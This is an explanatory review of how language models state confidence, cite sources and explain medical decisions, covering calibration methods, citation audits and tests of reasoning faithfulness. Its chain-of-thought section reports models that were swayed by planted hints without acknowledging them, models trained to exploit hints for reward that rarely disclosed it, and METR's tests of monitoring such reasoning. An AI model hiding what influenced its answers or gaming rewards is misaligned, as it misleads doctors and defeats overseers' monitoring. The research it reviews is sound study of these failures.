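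The researchers first trained a probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. The probe uses activity from after the model has processed the question and before it starts to answer. In one model, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 when the researchers grouped questions by accuracy.

Next they looked for a pattern of activity that controls the stated percentage. They asked for confidence under eleven instructions, ranging from cautious to bold, and subtracted the average activity behind low percentages from the average behind high ones. Adding this pattern to the model's activity as it writes, a technique called activation steering, could move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. The patterns for accuracy and for stated confidence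 were almost unrelated, which fits the idea that these models make little use of the information the probe picks up when they produce their percentages.

To correct the percentage the model states, Miao and Ungar adjust the probe's prediction using held-out questions, then steer the model by the amount that should make it state the adjusted figure. ECE on maths fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5. They describe this as a 4-to-7-fold improvement, but these figures give factors of 4.0 for Llama 3.1, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen2.5.

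The result has several limitations. The researchers compared the average of 50 stated percentages for each question with accuracy over 50 separate attempts. This tests whether the model can predict its success rate on a question, but the averaging assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to that question. They did not report AUROC. They also did not test the simplest alternative, showing the user the probe's number. If that number is accurate, steering the model to repeat it only adds the figure to the model's own text for a doctor to read.

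It is also unclear whether the correction would work on another subject. The steering pattern found on maths problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, but the researchers tested whether the steered percentages were accurate only on maths. The probe might mislead elsewhere.

### Temperature scaling

The correction that takes the least work adjusts the model's stated confidence without changing the model. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the log-odds of every confidence score by a single constant T, the temperature. Analysts choose the value of T that makes the known results for a set of held-out answers most probable. Another correction has the model generate rival answers and takes them into account.

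A confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a temperature T of 2 gives 1.47, which is a confidence of 81%. The same calculation turns 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%. A temperature above 1 moves confidences towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Dividing by T is the stretching step described for sepsis scores, without the shift that corrects for a new base rate.

Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. An exception is token confidence on multiple-choice questions, where rescaling the scores of all the options can slightly change the order between questions. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no temperature can lower it. If answers stated at 60% confidence are right 40% of the time, temperature scaling can't fix the mismatch, because it never moves a figure across 50%.

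A temperature also depends on the questions used to set it. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The right temperature is 1 for the easy questions and about 5.4 for the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far worse calibrated on ultrasound cases than on medical exam questions, so a temperature set on the exam questions would probably have done little to correct its confidence on the ultrasound cases.

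The methods therefore suit different users.

| Method | Calibration | Discrimination | What it requires | After a change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward | Better | Better | Retraining on questions with known answers | Ranking holds up; calibration error is lower than with ordinary training but still high |
| Calibration reward after a supervised stage | Better still | Better still | The same, plus 50 responses per question | Calibration improves further; ranking improves slightly |
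| Training on repeated samples | Better, but only two levels | Better, in the exploratory run | Retraining, plus ten marked responses per question | Small gain in ranking |
| Activation steering | Better on maths | Not reported | Access to internal activity, plus questions with known answers | Accuracy of the percentages not tested |
| Temperature scaling | Better | Unchanged | Past scores with known results | Needs a new temperature |

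A hospital that uses a commercial model through its public interface can usually apply only the last of these. This is still useful if the developer has already used a calibration reward. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the ranking of answers by confidence largely held when the subject changed, and the hospital can use its own records to correct the level of confidence. We don't know whether the same would hold for the largest models, because the experiments only used models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

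## Cited sources and whether they support the answer

A calibrated percentage shows how often answers of a certain kind are right, while a citation lets the reader check a particular answer, if the source exists, supports the claim and fits her case. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats these three conditions separately and notes that an ordinary list of sources often establishes only whether the sources exist, and sometimes fails to establish that.

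### How a system attaches citations

A model without a search tool writes references from memory, and many of them look right but are useless. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 4.6 to support answers about rare neuromuscular diseases with PubMed identifiers, the numbers that index medical articles. About four in five of the identifiers belonged to real articles on unrelated subjects. *Med-V1* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions, and both made the fewest supported claims when asked for article identifiers and the most when asked for ordinary references with authors and titles.

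Most systems that cite sources now search for relevant text before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup. The software divides its library into short chunks and converts each into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest chunks and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with reference markers. The search can miss the relevant passage, or return a chunk that leaves out an exception in the next paragraph. Even with the right passage, the model can add details from its training data or cite the wrong document.

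Other systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, because a document found afterwards can't have shaped the answer. The search also favours documents that agree with the answer, so if the answer is wrong, it may return a poor source that makes the same mistake or a passage that merely uses similar words.

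### SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program built to measure how often cited sources support medical answers. Members of the team explained an early version in *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2024). The program generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for physicians and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The model being tested answers each question and gives its sources.

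SourceCheckup then splits the answer into separate statements. For example, it would split "Start a blood thinner at once and continue for three months" into one statement about when to start and another about how long to continue. GPT-4 judges whether each source supports each statement. A statement passes if at least one source anywhere in the answer supports it, and an answer passes only if all its statements do.

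In the version published in April 2025, the researchers tested seven models on 800 questions and collected about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, some of which contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

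If each of GPT-4o's statements independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. Slightly more than half of its answers were, so either the answers contained very few statements or the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers.

Some of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the source closely. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with retrieval recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less energy. The recommendation may be right, but that source doesn't support it. In another answer, the model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a source with the opposite conclusion.

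Physicians checked GPT-4's verdicts by reviewing hundreds of statements and their sources. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than a physician. If each physician independently gives the right verdict 90% of the time, two of them will agree on 82% of statements. An equally accurate judge will agree with the majority verdict of three physicians on 88%, because the majority is right more often than any one physician.

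Automated judges can also be too strict. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of citations that human authors had made in computer science papers. GPT-4o accepted no wrong citations, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when given the cited paper's abstract and 36% to 38% when given the full text. Those citations often depended on specialist context, so the error rate is probably lower for plain medical statements. Even so, a reported rate of unsupported statements depends partly on the judge.

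### Google's AI Overviews and clinical tools

In a larger audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. A small open model called HallOumi checked each cited statement against the pages cited for it. After correcting for the checker's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

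After a child bumped their head, the parent received an overview with the instruction to keep the child awake. None of the pages cited in the overview contained that instruction.

The 56.7% estimate is approximate because the researchers based their correction on 100 hand-coded statements. HallOumi's labels differed from the human coders' on 19 of these, and in 16 of the 19 the coders found support that HallOumi had missed. The result also can't be compared directly with the 70% for GPT-4o in SourceCheckup, where any source in the answer could support a statement. The questions differed too, and Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier study of non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support.

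There is much less evidence about tools built for doctors. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI draw only on clinical sources, which should improve the quality of what they cite. *Promise or Precaution* had eleven clinicians in six countries search OpenEvidence for ten common conditions, and rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate. The score for argument and evidence was 75%. These ratings judge whole results on a general scale and don't measure how many claims the cited articles support.

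AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that a study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better on medical questions than the two clinical tools tested. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and serious methodological errors. Whichever side is right, a ranking of answers does not show whether the cited sources support them. A hospital choosing such a tool would have to check a sample of its citations against the articles.

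### The right document and the right passage

Suppose the software in an emergency department advises starting a blood thinner and cites a 60-page guideline, which the doctor has two minutes to check. The guideline recommends treatment before the scan when suspicion is high, "unless the risk of bleeding is high", and this patient had knee surgery ten days ago. If the software shows the whole sentence, the doctor sees the exception. If it names only the guideline, she probably won't find the sentence in time. If it quotes the sentence without its last clause, she may wrongly conclude that she has checked the advice.

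Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues tested citations at both levels, document and passage, in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (June 2026). Their method, FullCite, requires a model to follow every claim with a document's identifier and a passage copied from that document. They compared the results with reference answers that listed the right documents and passages. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 when only an instruction in the prompt enforced this format. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones.

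| Question set | Qwen3-8B: document | Qwen3-8B: passage | Gemma 3 12B: document | Gemma 3 12B: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 58 | 6 | 37 | 29 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields) | 56 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| ASQA (general knowledge) | 34 | 13 | 18 | 12 |

On every dataset, both models did better at naming documents than at finding passages. The paper calls the models reliable at identifying documents, which is too favorable a description for scores between 18 and 58. Part of the shortfall came from citing too few documents, since a model that cites two of five relevant documents and no irrelevant ones scores only 57. On BioASQ, where every question came with five documents, 82% of the citations went to the first two.

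The passage scores probably exaggerate the problem. They measure overlap with one reference passage, so a different passage that supports the claim equally well can count as a failure. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited passages supported the claims, its ratings were high on average.

FullCite also enforces exact quotation in two ways. The first checks the quotation as the model writes it and blocks any word that would depart from the source. The second lets the model write freely, then replaces its quotation with the closest passage in the document it names, which repairs slips such as writing "responsive" where the source has "responsible". The second method raised Qwen's passage score on ASQA from 13 to 62, but lowered Gemma's on BioASQ from 29 to 21. Both are small open models, so the results are little evidence of how the largest models would perform.

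In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models, including several of the largest, and found a related weakness. They gave the models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked 222 questions based on them. Each claim in an answer had to include a word-for-word quotation. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. The table gives the September 2026 results for seven of the models, as shares of each model's claims.

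| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | The same, after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

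Most of the models could copy text accurately, but they often quoted too little of it. Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of 97.7% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections each model had read for new quotations, Opus's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1% (last column). Its low score therefore mainly reflects a failure to quote available evidence, and doesn't mean that it invented most of its claims. Longer claims need more evidence, which explains some but not all of the difference between models.

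A partial quotation is still a problem for the doctor, because the missing part may be the dose or the exception. This seems fairly easy to fix, though, since software could run a similar search before displaying the answer. The test made retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had a language model generate the questions from the guidelines themselves.

### Answers from memory with a source attached

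All these tests measure citation correctness, but a model can answer from memory and cite a document that happens to agree, as in the earlier Berlin example.

Whether a model used the document it cites matters when the document changes. Suppose a model learned in training that the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg, and the hospital's guideline gives the same dose. The model answers from memory and cites the guideline, and the citation passes every check. The hospital then adopts a new edition that recommends 5 mg. A model that used the guideline would change its answer, but this one might keep recommending 10 mg and cite the new edition as support.

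Wallat and colleagues describe conditions that faithful citations should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on other grounds. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should not change either. Their 2024 experiment tested the second condition on Command R+, a model Cohere designed to answer from retrieved documents.

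The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited (two to four tokens on average, such as "Emperor penguin") and added it to the end of another document, where it supported nothing. They asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. A few matching words were often enough for the model to cite a document, especially one on the right subject.

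The paper's summary says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The researchers altered documents to attract citations, and the 57% is the share of those documents that the model cited. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be much lower. The test also can't show that the answers came from memory, because the model may have read the answer in the original source and then cited the altered document as well. It does show that a citation from this model is weak evidence that it used the document.

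### What drives a citation inside a model

Tests that examine only a model's output can't settle whether a document affected an answer, because the text looks the same either way. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) therefore intervened in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." After the answer, the model either opened a bracket for a citation or ended the sentence with a full stop.

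The researchers copied pieces of internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much the preference for a bracket over a full stop changed. For example, if the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, a copied piece that moves it from −4 to 0 restores half of the difference.

Activity at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. Copying that activity from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation. The model had apparently marked the name as also appearing in the document, and later parts of the network used that mark to determine whether to cite. If the model cites a document because it took the answer from there, activity at the answer should matter a great deal, but it was not among the strongest influences.

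The researchers also changed the citations directly. Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. Weakening other components removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. They may not be fully separate, because strengthening the same components also raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64% on a harder set of questions with several documents.

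van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Their design makes that conclusion less surprising than it sounds. The irrelevant documents were sentences of the same form about other subjects, so a matching name was a good guide to which document held the answer. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The results for Command R+ suggest that some models would fail it, but that is a different and much larger model. The researchers also did not trace how Llama produced its answers, so they couldn't measure how much the two processes overlap. Whether the written reasoning of newer models reveals what moved them is a separate problem.

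### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Readers short of time may treat citations they haven't opened as a sign that an answer is right. There is little evidence on whether this works. In the most direct test, the audit of AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against criteria physicians had written for that question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Accuracy was unrelated to the share of statements that the cited pages supported.

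Errors in the two automated graders would have hidden a weak relationship between citation support and accuracy, and the researchers could check only about half of all statements against a cited page. But there are good reasons to expect the relationship to be weak. A model can faithfully copy a false claim from an unreliable page, and the pages the overviews cited scored lower than Google's top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility. A model can also remember a claim correctly but cite a page that doesn't mention it, and the claim then counts as unsupported.

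Missing citations may be more useful as a warning than citations are as reassurance, though nobody has shown this. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing. The share was 6.4% for low-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies. Uncited overviews also tended to answer longer questions. If uncited overviews turned out to be less accurate, it might be because the questions were harder.

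Requiring citations can also make the answers better or worse. On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, the models in the FullCite study scored 39 out of 100 when they gave no citations, 82 when the prompt asked for them, and 69 or 64 when the software enforced them. When the prompt only asked for citations, the models often gave none, so many of the answers behind the highest score were hard to check.

None of these studies tests whether an answer with ten sources is more likely to be right than one with two. The AI Overviews that cited sources listed 8.5 on average, but by the audit's estimate more than four in ten of their cited statements lacked support.

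## Stated reasons and rejected alternatives

A language model can also explain in words why it chose one diagnosis and rejected another. MYCIN's explanations replayed rules the program had used, but a language model generates its explanation like any other text, so the explanation can be fluent and medically correct yet have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind an answer) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on indirect signs.

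Researchers often assume that a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed 42 medical AI papers that used chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sixteen treated that text as a way to interpret the model.

### The hint experiment

In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and then asks again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Hospital records often contain similar hints, such as a referral letter that names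 a suspected disease.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, treats this result as evidence against the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

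*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate greater openness. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

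Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions from general and graduate-level exams. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified 69.7% of those responses as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. But Young's hints were more explicit, DeepSeek-R1 may have changed since Anthropic's test, and Young's judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement.

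The choice of judge greatly affects measured faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied a second method to the same answers. It searched for telltale phrases and passed any reasoning without them to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
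|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods disagree most on cases involving the professor. A model may write that the professor favours C, work through the problem and then state that C is confirmed. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet's task was to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor. In 883 cases only the phrase search found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. The choice of method also moved one Qwen model from first place to seventh. Rates from different studies are therefore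 not comparable, and a rate such as 25% or 90% depends on the method as well as the model.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. In a sixth condition, Young only reordered the options, and 186 answers moved to the target. If about as many would have moved by chance under each hint, then in about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row, the hint had no influence to acknowledge. Excluding them would raise Sonnet's figure for that row from 36% to about 50%.

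A person who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young attributes the difference to systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short summaries that leave most things out, but the effect on the reader is the same.

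*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variant of the experiment in which researchers insert a thought into the model's reasoning, such as that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have adopted him. The inserted thoughts affect the model's answers, but the model does not report their influence.

### What an omitted hint leaves intact

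Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. All explanations leave something out, and one that omits the professor may still describe reasoning that mattered. They reproduced the usual result in three small open models, where the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

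Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer 16 times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one sample mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take the rise with repeated sampling as a sign that the model had left the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its samples will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 90% of the time, and a doctor who reads just one of that model's explanations will usually not see the hint mentioned.

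Their best evidence comes from moving text between prompts. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the professor hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and placed it after the same question with no hint. The probability of the hinted answer rose. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence and was not just an excuse added afterwards. That makes it more faithful in one sense, but it doesn't help the doctor much. If a colleague's guess leads the model to write a one-sided argument for that guess, she sees the argument but not why it is one-sided. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that a hint introduces a slight bias that builds up over many sentences.

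*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a stronger case for reading the reasoning. It points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR gave three models maths problems too hard for them to solve, with hints that ranged from simple to complicated. One hint gave the answer as the length of a sentence of dummy text plus 4,002. A model that can't work this out immediately has to do so in its reasoning, where someone can read it.

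Across 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models still often did not say they were using a clue, so they would have done worse on the stricter test. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and judge whether a model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that had not used one. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a similar effect of difficulty in eleven models.

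The test conditions favoured detection. METR wrote a special prompt to make the models use the clues, and a correct integer without a derivation looks suspicious. A plausible argument for a diagnosis such as pneumonia is easier to write, so reliance on a hidden clue may be harder to spot. Even at the error rates METR measured, about four in five flags would be false if only one answer in 100 depended on a hidden clue.

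The distinction between simple and complicated influences is still useful. A model that adjusts a dose for weight and kidney function probably has to write out the calculation, and the doctor can check it. A referral letter that says "probably pneumonia" requires no calculation, so it could sway the model without being mentioned in the reasoning. The doctor can still use the stated reasoning to catch a wrong dose or a misread X-ray, but she can't assume that it lists every influence, or that the model would have answered differently without the listed reasons. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for testers. Stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so grading the text can't replace experiments that change the input.

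### Why this diagnosis rather than that one

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P, but not Q?" (*Why this and not that?*, 2025). Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), argues that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". A doctor who asks why the software suspects a clot may mean "rather than pneumonia" or "rather than nothing serious", and the two questions have different answers. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) adds Lipton's condition that the answer must identify a causal difference between the two cases, so a fact that fits both equally well can't explain the choice between them.

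In an example with invented figures, the emergency department software has to choose between a clot in the lung and pneumonia. It assigns them equal probability before processing three findings, which are independent within each disease.

| Finding | Share of clot patients who have it | Share of pneumonia patients who have it | Effect on the odds of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above 110 | 50% | 50% | × 1 |
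| No fever | 80% | 40% | × 2 |
| Clear chest X-ray | 60% | 30% | × 2 |

The odds of a clot rather than pneumonia rise from even to 4 to 1, or 80% for a clot and 20% for pneumonia. The fast heartbeat is a reason to think the patient is ill, but not to prefer one diagnosis to the other. An explanation that lists it beside the other two findings looks better supported than it is.

The doctor also needs to know which findings would reverse the recommendation if they were different. Fever occurs in 20% of patients with a clot and 60% of those with pneumonia. If this patient had a fever, the odds of a clot would fall to 2 to 3, and pneumonia would be more likely, at 60%. A shadow on the X-ray occurs in 40% of patients with a clot and 70% of those with pneumonia. If this patient's X-ray showed one, a clot would still be more likely, at 53%. A plain list of reasons would not show this difference,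 because the absence of a fever and the absence of a shadow each doubled the odds of a clot.

A good account of the rejected diagnosis would therefore be: "Pneumonia has a 20% chance. The lack of fever and the clear X-ray count against it, but a fever would make it the more likely diagnosis." The percentage matters because the doctor can't tell from "no fever" alone whether pneumonia has a 20% chance or a 1% chance. At 20%, the doctor may want to keep checking the patient's temperature, or to start antibiotics as well.

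### Testing the reason for a rejection

Researchers have tested whether language models can identify a change that would reverse their decision. They ask the model to edit the input so that its answer would change, then give it the edited input in a new conversation, without its earlier answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), models often didn't give the answer their edit was supposed to produce. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that models don't know what would change their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also compares the edited words with the evidence people had marked as relevant, since an edit can change the answer for reasons no person would accept. A statement such as "a fever would change my recommendation" therefore needs checking.

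Very few experiments directly test the reasons models give for rejecting an option. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, surveys the closest experiments, finds none that supplies the fact a model had called missing, and runs one that does. The models chose between people or films with short profiles, then named a candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, a small Llama model ruled out a 1921 film and said its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to the same profile had no effect, nor did adding either sentence to another film's profile.

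The added sentence was false, but this doesn't affect the test, because the only complaint in the model's output was that the profile lacked such a fact. For about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

The results are mixed. In the clearest comparison, with three models and four options per question, the missing fact changed the choice in 25 cases where the unrelated sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. The net difference of 18 out of about 380 cases, or roughly 5%, was statistically significant, but the same comparison was not significant with three other models or with six options. In the six-option version, an unrelated sentence also changed the choice more often when Rastogi put it in the runner-up's profile than in the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned. Any change to the runner-up's profile may therefore be enough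 to cause some of the switches.

An effect of 5% doesn't rule out that the other reasons influenced the decisions. Adding a date of death answers the stated objection but doesn't make the film the right answer, and a model may have had several grounds for rejecting it. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The 32% is more useful to someone reading such explanations because it is easy to act on. If the software's stated reason for rejecting pneumonia is that the record shows no fever, the doctor can check the temperature chart.

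This is one researcher's study of small open models on questions about people and films. There is even less evidence in medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found at least one clinical version of the hint experiment and recommends extending such tests from multiple-choice answers to the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors work with.

### Using rival answers to correct the confidence

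Rejected alternatives can improve a confidence score even when the reasons for rejecting them are unreliable. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) observe that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever answer it sees. It might give a 60% chance that an unfamiliar actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990, even though the probabilities of two incompatible answers can't total more than 100%.

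In this method, the model generates rival answers and rates each one in a separate request. If it gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to three incompatible answers, the ratings add up to 2.4, and dividing by that total lowers the first to 0.375. If the rivals had received 0.05 each, the first would have stayed at 0.9. The requests must be separate because a model that rates all the answers together can adjust the ratings to add up to 1, which would hide the inconsistency.

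The full formula also allows for rivals that overlap. Write f(c₀) for the rating of the main answer and f(c) for the rating of a rival c. The adjusted rating is

f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · d(c)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. A small separate model, which judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another, supplies the two weights. The weight u(c) is lower when other rivals imply c, so two wordings of the same rival count half each. The weight d(c) is the probability that c contradicts the main answer, averaged over both orders of comparison. If the rival rated 0.8 turns out to be the main answer in other words, its weight is zero, the total falls to 1.6 and the adjusted rating is 0.56. The floor of 1 prevents the formula from raising a rating. Without it, a doubtful answer rated 0.3 would rise to 0.75 if its only rival had 0.1.

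Wang and Stengel-Eskin then average the adjusted rating with agreement confidence. With an agreement confidence of 0.6, the final score in the first example is (0.375 + 0.6)/2, or about 0.49. The table shows results for a small open model on trivia and for GPT-4.1 on harder factual questions. The ratings are P(True) scores in every row except the last.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE / Brier / AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE / Brier / AUROC |
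|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.64 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.75 |
| Adjusted rating | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.22 / 0.73 |
| Adjusted rating averaged with agreement | 0.10 / 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.18 / 0.79 |
| The same, with written percentages | – | 0.16 / 0.25 / 0.61 |

Lower scores alone could explain the fall in ECE. The rise in AUROC is better evidence because it means the rivals helped separate right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, agreement remained below the level of the combined method even with 100 samples instead of ten. For GPT-4.1, however, the probability of the answer's own wording had an AUROC of 0.80, slightly better than the combined method.

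The last row matters most to a hospital whose supplier doesn't provide token probabilities. Calibration was still better than with agreement alone, but the ranking was much worse (0.61 against 0.75). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with 0.70 against 0.75. Such a hospital would do better to decide which answers to double-check by counting how often repeated samples agree.

Diagnoses raise two further difficulties. A patient can have a clot and pneumonia at once, so the contradiction weight for that pair has to be low, but the small model that sets it may set it too high. The result also depends on which alternative diagnoses are listed. If the model rates a clot at 0.8 and pneumonia at 0.6, and the two exclude each other, the clot's adjusted rating is 0.57. Adding a heart attack at 0.6 lowers it to 0.4, so if nobody thought to list a relevant disease, the clot's rating stays too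 high.

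## How people use confidence scores and explanations

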